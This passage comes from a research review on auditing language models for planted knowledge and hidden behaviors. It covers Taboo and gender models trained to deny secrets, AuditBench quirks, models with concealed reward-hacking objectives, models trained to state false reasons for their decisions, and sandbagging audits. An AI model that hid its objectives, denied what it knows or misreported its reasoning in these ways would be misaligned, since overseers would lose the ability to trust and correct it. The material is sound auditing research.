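For the first version of the paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated chat. They later found that this biased the models' activations toward their secrets and made methods that read the internals look unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related chat, and the figures above come from the retrained models. A constant bias toward "gold" would put the word in the activations even during refusals, which don't require it, and so could hide the difference between hints and refusals.

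The correction mentions inflated results only for the Taboo models. A bias is also harder to tell from real knowledge in the gender model. A Taboo model has no reason to represent "gold" in a conversation about posture, but a model that assumes every user is a woman might well represent that in every conversation. Mixing in unrelated chat should weaken the bias, but it could also teach the model that the user's gender usually doesn't matter.

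### Probes for facts about the user

To get the contrasting examples that a probe needs, Balasubramanian and Feizi had a language model write 25 pairs of sentences that differ in gender but otherwise say nearly the same thing. From the average activations on the female sentences, m_F, and the male ones, m_M, they calculated a direction

d = (m_F − m_M) / ‖m_F − m_M‖

They then ran the trained and original models on the same question and scored the difference at the pronouns:

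score = d · (h_trained − h_original)

A positive score means fine-tuning moved the model toward "female". The subtraction reveals a shift that is the same in every conversation, which the trained model's scores alone wouldn't show.

This simple probe identified the gender 94% of the time, compared with 91% for an activation oracle and 72% for a sparse autoencoder. None of the methods had access to the model's reply. The probe did best on ordinary questions and the oracle on direct ones. The autoencoder scored 58% on direct questions, far below the 87.0% that Cywiński and colleagues reported. The two studies used different layers, and Balasubramanian and Feizi kept 20 feature descriptions per question instead of 200, so neither figure is a general measure of how well autoencoders work on this model.

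The ranking changed for the secret words. Over 20 Taboo models, the oracle was right 80% of the time, counting closely related words as correct, while the autoencoder scored 51%. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method scored 73%, using a language model in place of a probe. The language model looked up the passages of ordinary text that had produced the most similar activations and guessed the word from what they had in common. A probe needs a named attribute with examples of each value, which is easy to arrange for gender but not for a word that could be any noun. The scores may depend on the version of the Taboo models, since those trained without unrelated chat can be unusually easy to read.

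Work on ordinary chat models suggests that more than one direction can represent the same attribute. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets them change it. They trained two kinds of linear probe on conversations with known attributes. For a "reading" probe, they added an unfinished sentence like "I think the gender of this user is" and took the activations at its end. For a "control" probe, they took the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot would reply. Directions from the control probes worked better for changing the chatbot's replies.

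This may be because the model has to retrieve the attribute to name it in the unfinished sentence, while an ordinary reply only requires taking it into account. Researchers could try both kinds of probe on the gender model. A reading probe would show whether the model can produce the planted fact when a sentence requires it, and a control probe would be more likely to find what influences its advice about iron. Training the model to deny the knowledge might affect the reading probe's results more than the control probe's.

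#### What other people believe

Gender is a simple attribute, and a model could store it much as it stores a fact about a city. Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned about systems that can predict people's mistakes, which involves the harder task of representing a belief that someone holds but the model has reason to think is false.

There is evidence that language models can do this to some extent. Also in 2024, Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang gave models short stories in which something changes and a character may or may not notice. Linear probes on the activations could predict whether a statement was true in the story and, separately, whether the character would think it was. Changing the activations along the directions from these probes changed how well the models answered questions about the characters' beliefs.

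In these stories, the prompt supplies everything the model needs to work out what the character believes. A planted version would have to put the belief in the weights. For example, researchers could train a model on replies suited to users who wrongly think antibiotics cure colds, without any reply mentioning the mistake. A good reading method would then need to find the belief and identify it as the user's. A truth probe alone wouldn't be enough, because the model should still represent the claim as false.

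### Behaviors aimed at users

Four of the AuditBench behaviors concern how a model treats its users. They are dispositions rather than facts about anyone, but some depend on what the model can tell about the user. Sheshadri and colleagues describe how easily their agent found each one.

| Behavior | When it appears | How often the agent identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | In nearly every reply | Reliably, with chat alone |
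| Encouraging emotional attachment | In nearly every reply | Reliably, with chat alone |
| Deference | When the user is wrong | 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, 41 of 64 with summaries of automated test conversations |
| Favoritism toward Anthropic researchers | When the user claims to be one | Rarely with chat alone; 15 of 16 runs (SDF) and 14 of 16 (TD) when the model wrote user messages |

If an agent nearly always finds flattery and emotional bonding in ordinary conversation, the form of training can't make much difference to how easily it finds them. These behaviors are poor tests of a reading method for the same reason. The figures for deference pool the SDF and TD models at both levels of hardening, so they don't show whether one form was easier to audit, but they do show that the agent needed longer conversations to find it. A model that agrees with its user's mistakes looks normal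 until the user makes one, and often for a few turns afterward.

Favoritism is the best of the four for comparing the two forms, because it is hard to find and depends on who the user is. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent find it. Most of them used a fixed set of general questions, none of which suggested that the user worked at Anthropic. The gender model's planted fact could be read on unrelated questions because it applies to all users. A rule about one group of users may leave no trace in the activations until someone from that group appears, just as a Taboo model's secret is hard to find when the model isn't giving a hint.

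The successful tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, and they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the training transcripts, in which such users appear. But when they first trained the behavior into the TD models, they computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, so this stage did not directly train the models to write like an Anthropic researcher. The models may have learned what their users are like from the replies they were trained to give them. If so, they learned about users through behavior, as the gender model did. This is uncertain because the later training against confession used more of these conversations, and the assistant's replies may have mentioned Anthropic.

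The SDF and TD versions nearly tied, but every AuditBench SDF model also saw some demonstrations during that later training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) installs four of the AuditBench behaviors, including this one, with synthetic documents alone. In its wording, the behavior applies when the user "claims to do AI safety research at Anthropic". A model can follow that rule by reacting to a phrase in the prompt, so even a successful search for the rule would reveal little about how the model represents people.

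### A twin trained on documents

The best comparison for planted knowledge about users would be a second gender model that learns the user's gender from documents. It would start from the same Gemma model and train on text like Model A's. A male version would train on the same documents with the gender changed. Both would also train on the same unrelated chat data as the existing models.

The new models would also need training to deny the knowledge, but the same 150 refusals might not be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before any such training, AuditBench's SDF models admitted to their hidden behavior on about 51% of test prompts and its TD models on about 9%. If the document-trained gender model revealed what it had learned about the user from its documents, nobody would need to examine its activations. The researchers would therefore have to match the models on how often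 they deny the fact as well as how often they use it.

The 400 two-option questions already offer a way to measure how well a model uses what it knows about the user. A document-trained model might do poorly on them. If so, it may be cleaner to weaken the existing models than to add documents that are close to demonstrations. Stopping their training early or scaling down their LoRA corrections could bring both kinds of model to the same score.

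The researchers could then apply the same probe, oracle and autoencoder to all the models, using questions about posture and eye strain. They should take readings at "my", as before, and also at phrases such as "the assistant's subscribers" in ordinary text. If the document-trained model represented women at "the assistant's subscribers" but not at "my", it would have learned a fact about a product's customers without applying it to the person asking the question. An auditor who took readings only at the pronouns would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about its users.

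## Models trained on both, and models whose words and behavior disagree

Comparing a matched pair of gender models, one trained on documents and one on answers, would show which form of knowledge a method detects. Many published models can't be used for this comparison because their training combines the two. AuditBench's SDF models were also trained on demonstrations, and the model that prints a section sign during tests was trained first on documents and then on edited transcripts. When a method succeeds on such a model, it may have detected the text of the documents, the trained behavior, or something that only the combination produced.

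### Documents first, then behavior

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues used this order to give a model a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about flaws in reward models, the models that score an assistant's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal its objective. The finished model also exploited flaws that the later training had never rewarded. It must have learned about those flaws from the documents, while the later training taught it to act on such information.

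Anthropic has since repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, starting with documents about 52 reward-model biases. The resulting model also generalized the objective, and attempts to expose it through conversation failed.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the original model without telling them its objective or how it was trained. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not find it.

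This success doesn't show that an autoencoder can detect an objective itself, because the text alone could have left features about its subject, as with the models trained on baking documents. Searching the training data would also turn up those documents whether or not the model had adopted the objective. To tie a feature to the behavior, a researcher would have to find it active when the model acts on one of the biases and inactive when a copy trained only on the documents gets the same request. The request could be an ordinary user asking for a recipe, to which the biased model adds chocolate.

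In October 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues used the same order to plant a rule about testing. Their documents described a model that adds type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code when someone is testing the model, but not in ordinary use. The documents also said that a cue involving a fictional evaluation company always means a test. The researchers then trained the model further on its own answers, selected for using type hints in test settings. This second stage didn't directly train the model to leave type hints out in ordinary use.

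Hua and colleagues reduced the planted behavior by steering the model toward acting as if it were in ordinary use. They had computed the steering vector from the model before any of this training, so it couldn't have captured the wording of the documents, as a vector from the finished model might have. The planted rule apparently used a distinction between testing and ordinary use that the model already represented.

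The section-sign model shows more directly what a second stage of training can change. After training on the documents alone, it could already print the sign, but it reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to print it. Donnelly and colleagues then trained it on 5,000 edited transcripts and about 31,600 preference pairs. On one large set of exam questions, the final model printed the sign in 99.7% of answers. Its reasoning identified the prompt as a test question in 17% of the samples checked, compared with 34.5% for the original model.

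The final model can also describe its rule when asked, but it doesn't follow the rule everywhere. When told in a system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation, it produced the sign in 94.3% of answers to one set of harmful requests, up from 5.0%. Given the same statement, it produced the sign in only 6.3% and 0.4% of cases on two sets of tasks where it acts as an agent. Donnelly and colleagues point out that these tasks look very different from the prompts in the second stage. The documents described a general rule, but the later examples may have limited where the model applies it.

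### What neither stage does alone

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, measured the effect of each training stage separately. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictional characters, who each had two unrelated behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping human friends. They trained a model on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers that demonstrated only one of the two behaviors, which for Ducky was the rubber-duck style.

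Training on the documents alone left both behaviors at or near 0%, and training on the demonstrations alone produced only the demonstrated behavior. After both stages of training, the behavior that was not demonstrated appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions, across two models and all three characters. For example, a model whose demonstrations showed only cheerful science lessons also urged users to let their friendships fade.

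Demonstrating a different behavior had much less effect. In the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, training on an alternative, such as explaining science like an ordinary teacher, brought out the undemonstrated behavior at most 10% of the time, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching demonstrations. For at least one character, though, the documents taught this distinction. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for writing its documents included the claim that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with documents that only mention both preferences.

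The documents affected the model even before the second stage. When Hahm and colleagues took a model trained only on the documents and instructed it to show the first behavior, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model. Steering toward the first behavior also brought out the second, at rates of 60% to 90% with the best settings. This still worked after the researchers removed the second behavior's direction from the steering vector, so a simple overlap between the two directions can't fully explain the link.

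An auditor who tested the document-trained model only with ordinary questions would find nothing. An auditor who examined the finished model might find the advice about friends and look for its source in the demonstrations, which don't contain it. The source can be even harder to trace when it is spread over several documents. In one experiment, some documents paired discouraging friendships with the rubber-duck style, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. No document mentioned both the rubber-duck style and whisky, but training on the style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers.

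The first stage can also combine descriptions with examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models on documents about a special token that marks a mode in which an AI assistant behaves badly. Some documents only described this behavior, and others included examples of it. All the models then had the same fine-tuning on risky advice. Documents with examples consistently did more to limit the resulting misalignment, although descriptions alone also helped. The set with examples contained nearly twice as much text, so the amount of distinct material may explain part of the difference.

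### Models trained to explain themselves falsely

The researchers discussed so far varied what a model reads and what it practices. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) kept the trained behavior the same and varied what the model says about it. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten attributes, including price, color and condition. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the attributes.

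A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to give a correct reason after each answer, such as "yes, because" followed by the attributes that mattered. The last third learned to give a confident reason based entirely on attributes the rule doesn't use. The hidden rule is a behavioral implant in all three groups because the models learn it from decisions, but the second group is also trained on statements of the rule.

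An automated auditor received ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one extra tool. It guessed the rule behind the decisions, and a second language model used that guess to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. To question a model, the researchers gave it its own answer followed by the word "because" and let it continue. The table shows how often the second model's predictions matched the audited model's decisions.

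| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No reasons | Correct reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to answer correctly, and was worse than not asking when it had learned to answer falsely. In the other two groups, the two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points, and relevance patching did better than the other. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit in any group.

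Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much any internal method can help:

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here Acc is the best accuracy possible with the information in parentheses. D is the set of observed decisions, V is the model's stated reasons and W is the output of the internal method. The term I measures how much W reveals about the model's decision Y on a new case X, beyond what the auditor already knows. If I is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information), the method can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the stated reasons already reveal the whole rule, it can add nothing. So a good internal method can look useless on a benchmark where models readily explain their decisions. If the benchmark doesn't include asking the models for their reasons, the method can get credit for information the auditor could have obtained by asking.

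A simple program with no access to the model's internals scored close to relevance patching, so the gains from gradients look less impressive. The program generated 200,000 random rules of the right general form, discarded those that conflicted with the ten decisions, and predicted each new case by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% on models without reasons and 78.5% on models with false ones. However, it was given the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

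Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in identifying which attributes the rule uses. On models without reasons, it raised the auditor's score on this task from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Much of that advantage disappeared when the auditor also had to find exact thresholds, such as the highest acceptable price.

#### Representing a task and computing a decision

To explain why most internal methods failed, Zhong and colleagues distinguish between representing a task and computing a decision. A model that reads about a used white BMW represents its make, color and condition, even if only one of them affects the answer. If the rule is to buy only used cars, the decision depends on condition alone. An auditor using a method that reports everything the model represents can't tell which part matters to the decision.

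Gradients address the second question more directly. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let eₜ be the vector that represents word t at the model's input. The importance of that word is

‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

which measures how strongly a small change to the word's vector would affect the decision. Adding up these values over the words for an attribute gives the attribute's score. Relevance patching modifies the backward calculation that produces the gradients.

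Zhong and colleagues then tested what determined each method's scores for five attributes in 80 car-buying models. The table's first column of figures gives the share of variation in the scores explained by which attribute was being scored, and the second gives the additional share explained by whether the rule used that attribute.

| Method | Which attribute it is | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
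| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradients | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly reflected general differences between words. For color, however, its scores were higher when the rule ignored color. Autoencoder features for car brands, safety and condition were often active, but this was because the prompt described a car. When the researchers instead ranked features by their effect on the decision, the descriptions of the top features rarely mentioned a car's attributes. Better descriptions might therefore help, although the results don't show how much.

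These were also small models trained on a single narrow task. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens improved most on the retrained versions that regained the most general ability.

The distinction also matters for knowledge about users. If a feature for women were active while Model B read a question about posture, that would show only that the model represents the planted fact, not that its answer depends on that fact.

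Gradients did best on Pando, but they wouldn't solve this problem in the same way. They assign importance to words in the prompt, so they suit rules about visible information. The user's gender is the same in all of Model B's conversations, and no prompt states it. A gradient method might show that the model relies on "my" when it recommends iron, but not what the model has learned to associate with "my".

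### Stating, acting and representing

A model can state a fact, act on it or represent it internally, and evidence that it does one of these is not necessarily evidence that it does the others. The Pando models with false reasons state one rule and follow another. The dispatcher models that recited their charter but chose the cheapest crew showed a similar mismatch between words and behavior, although nobody had trained them to misdescribe themselves. For behavior that nobody planted, Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of only 0.04 between what models did and what the models predicted they would do when given a general description of the situation.

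*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested all three abilities in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Agarwal trained one version on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving out the same five ingredients. The rule against using these ingredients never appeared in the training recipes. The table shows the results on 100 new dishes.

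| Test | Original model | Trained on recipes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all five when listing what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Number of the five it names as ones it avoids | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Says a professional chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Both versions followed the rule but almost never stated it. This may be because the models had become less likely to mention these ingredients at all, even when describing someone else's cooking (last row). A model can't name garlic as something it avoids if training has taught it not to write "garlic". The original model avoided nothing, so its 0.48 must reflect lucky guesses rather than self-knowledge that training then removed.

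The model listed no more ingredients when the recipe data also included 20 questions and answers that named all five. Agarwal also tried rewarding a model for avoiding the ingredients when speaking for itself and including them when describing a chef, but that model ended up including them almost everywhere.

Agarwal also trained probes to predict from the prompt which of the five ingredients a model would leave out of its recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient. This small gain may have nothing to do with the rule. The probed model left out garlic only 19% of the time, so it wasn't following the rule consistently. A probe can also do well by recognizing the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish is unlikely to contain soy sauce whatever the model has learned.

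The model's list of what it would use predicted its recipes better, at 87.8%. Agarwal takes this as evidence that the model can still access the constraint and fails only when asked to list what it avoids. But listing ingredients is very close to writing a recipe, and the same habits would affect both. The model may only be acting consistently in two formats, which doesn't require it to represent a rule.

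A model can also fail to state something because it was trained not to. Sheshadri and colleagues report that AuditBench's SDF models disclosed their behavior more readily than its TD models, even after both were trained against confession. What a model leaves unstated is therefore a poor measure of what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an additional set of weights that makes models report their learned behaviors. With this adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models stated their planted behavior at least some of the time. The adapter was trained on models with other behaviors, so the information specific to each behavior probably came from the audited model. But the adapter may have created the link between that information and the model's words, in which case the unmodified model had no self-description to suppress.

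A researcher could test Model B's three abilities separately and then look for connections between them. Asking for the user's gender tests whether the model can state it, though the real gender model has been trained to refuse. The question about iron tests whether the model acts on the user's gender, and a probe at "my" tests whether the model represents it. The researcher could then shift the activations at "my" from female toward male. If the recommended dose fell from 18 to 8 milligrams, that would suggest the model uses the representation in its advice. The researcher could also force the model to complete the sentence "The user is a" before and after the same change. If the dose changed but the completion didn't, the representation would be affecting the model's advice without determining what it says about the user.

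## Using both forms to test a search method

A search method may detect one form of implant more reliably than the other. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, would have rated their auditing agent more highly if they had tested it only on document-trained models. A fair test should include models with the same content planted in each form, as well as models without the content, since a method that flagged every model would find every implant.

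### Building the pair

Suppose the planted fact is again that an assistant's users are women. A researcher writes one account of the fact and its consequences, then has a language model turn it into documents to train one copy of the original model and answers to train another. Both sets should cover the same subjects, such as iron and clothing. Otherwise, an effect of subject could be mistaken for an effect of form.

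| Copy of the original model | Training data | If the search reports that the users are women |
|---|---|---|
| Document implant | Documents saying that the users are women | A find |
| Answer implant | Answers that suit women | A find |
| Document control | Documents of the same types about bridges | A false alarm |
| Answer control | Answers to questions about bridges | A false alarm |
| Untouched model | None | A false alarm, unless the model already assumed this |

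The bridge models show whether a method reacts to fine-tuning in general or to the format of the training text. They don't replace controls on the same topic, in this case models trained to treat users as men.

The untouched model is an uncertain negative, because nobody knows everything it learned in pretraining. A model that is known to be ignorant takes much more work to make, since someone has to keep the knowledge out of its training data from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for one area of biology. The filtered models did badly on a multiple-choice test of the subject, possibly just because they had seen few such tests. But after training on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, they still did significantly worse than an unfiltered model, so ignorance is the more likely explanation.

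The two implants should show the behavior equally often, as most of the models in *The Model Organism Lottery* roughly do. Wang and colleagues also measure how often a behavior appears when its cue is absent. Here, the researcher could use prompts in which users mention that they are men. If the document implant then switches to 8 milligrams of iron while the answer implant still recommends 18, the document implant has probably learned an assumption it can revise, while the answer implant has probably learned a fixed habit. The implants would then differ in content as well as form, even if the two models gave the same answers to every ordinary prompt.

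Testing each implant at one expression rate isn't enough either. Szablewski and colleagues matched each quirk at a single rate and suggest training models at several. A researcher could see where a method begins to fail by using implants that show the behavior on 20%, 50% and 80% of relevant prompts. An empty result might then be good evidence that a model has no strong implant, but it would barely help rule out a weak one. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for analyzing genetic sequences, similarly argues for planting signals in data because an empty result is worth much less if the analysis would have missed a planted effect of similar size.

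The searchers shouldn't know which models have an implant, what it is or how many there are, and they should commit to an answer before they see the answer key. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked blind searchers to distinguish models that hide their abilities from harmless decoys. At first, the searchers wrongly flagged all three decoys. The test included ten models in all, too few to estimate detection rates.

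A researcher testing methods that read activations also has to check that the models' replies don't reveal which models are planted. Josh Clymer describes one such check in *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*. Clymer's team collected every input a detector used, along with the planted model's replies, and asked GPT-4 whether each reply came from a planted or a normal model. If GPT-4 does no better than chance, a successful detector must be using something other than the replies.

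### When the control itself fails

A method can miss a positive control because the control doesn't contain what it should. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example. Its positive control removes a direction that should matter for predicting a particular word, so the removal should damage predictions of that word more than other predictions. In one layer of a small model, the removal damaged the other predictions more 93% of the time, and the test detected only 7% of the removals. Anyone who hadn't checked the control would have concluded that the test was nearly useless. In the two settings where the control mostly worked, the test detected 79% and 100% of the removals.

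The equivalent check for a planted model is whether it uses the fact, so that a copy that never learned the fact isn't counted as a miss. This check has to rely on behavior, not the search's own score. Otherwise, the researcher would discard the implants that the search can't find and overestimate the search's sensitivity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* has a milder form of this problem because it used the same score to validate the control and to detect it.

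A control can also show that researchers are measuring in the wrong place. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much various directions in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model overlap with a set of directions for moral content. The positive control, other moral directions, scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at the last token before the model's reply. This was below the 95th percentile for random directions with matching statistics (0.557), so a low score at that token can't show that anything is absent.

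The explanation is that activations there vary in few independent ways. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals the number of dimensions if all of them vary equally, and falls toward 1 as one comes to dominate. The value was 14.7 at this token and above 40 at tokens in the request itself. In such a narrow space, random directions overlap with almost anything.

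Researchers can check a search method with less work by inserting an artificial signal instead of training the model to have a new property. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested its main measurement on artificial directions whose correct readings were 2 and 4, and got 2.00 and 4.00. This is good evidence that the measurement works. But it doesn't show that training would store a fact about users in a form the measurement can detect, so it can't replace trained implants.

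### Damage from the training

A planted model can pass all these checks even if its training has damaged it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues propose that a planted model should show its behavior, keep its general abilities and produce natural outputs. They measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat replies. To measure naturalness, they ask a judge to distinguish between the planted and original models' reasoning on mathematics problems. They also count how many tokens decoded from the difference between the two models' activations relate to the implant.

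They applied these tests to 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. The table shows the results for the models with false baking facts.

| Training | Chat score (MT-Bench) | Judge identifies the source of the reasoning | Tokens related to the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.34 | 50% (chance) | 0% |
| Documents only | 5.24 | 50% | 22.5% |
| Documents, mixed | 5.15 | 54% | 25.2% |
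| Transcripts only | 5.14 | 56% | 0% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 3.85 | 58% | 0% |
| Preference pairs only | 5.30 | 48% | 0.1% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 5.01 | 52% | 0% |
| Integrated | 5.59 | 51% | 0% |

The document models chat almost normally, but nearly a quarter of their decoded tokens are words like "recipe" and "Ingredient". Mixing in web text did not remove this trace. The transcript models have no such trace, but the one trained on mixed data is much worse at chat. After their experiments, Szablewski and colleagues found many duplicates in the chat data they had mixed in, which may be part of the reason.

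Either form of training can leave traces or damage the model. Among the models that favor Italian food, the document models had traces of only 4.6% and 0.3%, while a model trained on preference pairs had a larger trace of 5.5%. The chat score of the mixed document model also fell to 3.67. Researchers therefore have to measure both traces and damage in each pair of models, rather than assume that documents always leave traces and transcripts always cause damage.

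Document training can leave traces in ordinary output too. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 completions from AuditBench's smaller Qwen models trained on documents, generated without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. The fictional names PRISM-4 or Nexus appeared in 15.2% of them. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behavior. Commenters dispute how serious the damage is. One of AuditBench's makers attributes these models' broken reasoning to a training format that left reasoning out, and notes that the main results used Llama. Another commenter finds most of the evidence of damage weak, but agrees that the planted behaviors are too prominent for a hard auditing test.

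#### Does damage make an implant harder to find?

Across the 19 OLMo models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more general knowledge. After Wang and colleagues removed average differences between the three quirks, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92). This is the reverse of what one might expect, since a model closer to the original should have less to reveal.

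This result holds only when the lens is applied to the planted model alone. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations, the correlation was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample, and activation oracles showed no clear relationship either way. Most of the 0.76 correlation also reflects a gap between models trained on preference pairs and those trained on documents or transcripts. A randomly chosen model from the first group scored higher than one from the second 90% of the time on MMLU and 96% of the time on the logit lens. Preference training might improve both scores without either affecting the other.

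Wang and colleagues' analysis of 80 Pando models shows how misleading such a correlation can be. Models with more general ability had hidden rules that were easier to recover, even for an auditor that saw only ten decisions and never used the model. The model's general ability couldn't have helped that auditor. The correlation arose because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them. Once the researchers accounted for how simple each rule was, the correlations with general ability disappeared.

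They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have three biases in medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Among models with this bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less of the bias in those that kept more chat ability (a correlation of −0.40). Among models biased by the patient's race, it revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (0.49). So no simple correction for damage would work for every implant, and it's safer to make sure the two models in a pair have equally intact abilities.

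#### Two remedies

The first remedy is preference training, or DPO. For a question x with a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, Wang and colleagues minimize

L = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x) ) − log( p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x) ) ] ) − α · log p(y₊|x)

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the original, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first term measures both replies against the original model, and has little further effect once the preferred reply is well ahead. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the training answer toward certainty. On the three medical biases, preference-trained models kept 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original's accuracy on medical questions.

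The last term is needed because a model can widen the gap by making both replies less likely. Without it, the average rate of one bias fell from 63% to 17%. Some models repeated a single token, and those trained more gently never learned the bias.

The second remedy is to merge the trained model back toward the original:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W_trained

In one model with an age bias, the bias stayed just as strong when the researchers reduced q from 1 (the fully trained model) to 0.8, and fell below their threshold only at 0.6 and lower. As they reduced q over the whole range they tried, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Merging is also an easy way to make implants of several strengths, but the behavior doesn't fall in proportion to q, so researchers have to measure how often it occurs at each setting.

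These remedies are awkward to apply to a matched pair. Preference training suits the answer implant but has no standard counterpart for documents, so using it on only one model would add a second difference between the two. Merging works on any pair of weights, although Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument for it assumes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which ordinary document training lacks. They also advise against mixing in chat data, which made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. But those models had almost no trace in their activations for mixing to remove. Document implants often leave such a trace, so the advice may not apply to them.

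### How much an empty result is worth

Let K mean that the model has the knowledge. Let s be the search's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the share of models without the knowledge that it flags. After an empty result, Bayes' rule gives

P(K | nothing found) = P(K)·(1 − s) / [ P(K)·(1 − s) + (1 − P(K))·(1 − f) ]

The numerator is the chance that the knowledge is there and the search misses it. The second term in the denominator is the chance that the knowledge isn't there and the search correctly finds nothing.

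Suppose the chance of K before the search is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the search finds nothing and its sensitivity is 90%, the chance of K falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. With a sensitivity of 30%, it falls only to about 42%. These inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured them for knowledge about users. The table also includes a starting chance of 90%, which may be more realistic for a model trained on ordinary human text.

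| Sensitivity | Chance that the knowledge is there, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 49% |
| 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 60% | 30% | 79% |
| 30% | 42% | 87% |

If there is strong reason to expect that a model knows about people, even a very good search that finds no such knowledge should lower that expectation only slightly. Claiming that a model knows little about people requires independent reasons to expect this, such as filtered training data, as well as a search that finds nothing.

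If the search finds 90% of document implants and 30% of answer implants, and the two forms seem equally likely, its overall sensitivity is 60%. After an empty result, the chance that the model has the knowledge is still 30%. Testing the search only on document implants would have put that chance at 10%. If the model does have the knowledge, the odds are now seven to one that it is in the form the search usually misses.

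#### Uncertainty about the sensitivity

Researchers have to estimate sensitivity from a limited number of controls. If a search finds 16 of 20 implants, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from roughly 58% to 92%. If the chance that the knowledge is there was 50% before the search, an empty result could lower it to anywhere from about 8% to 30%. If the search found 80 of 100 implants instead, the interval would narrow to about 71–87%.

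This calculation assumes 20 separate implants. Running an agent 16 times on one model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, measures how reliably the agent finds that implant but tests only one implant. Copies of one fact planted at different strengths aren't fully independent either. A researcher who wants 20 controls for each form should plant around 20 different facts.

A search method's false-alarm rate needs to be measured separately. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) describes a comparison meant to show whether extra data from inside an image classifier helps a probe. The comparison flagged 16 of 20 cases with a planted signal, but also 11 of 20 in which the extra data was noise. With those rates and a 50% starting chance that a signal is present, a positive result would raise that chance only to 59%, compared with 94% if the false-alarm rate were 5%. A negative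 result is affected less. It would lower the chance to 31% instead of 17%.

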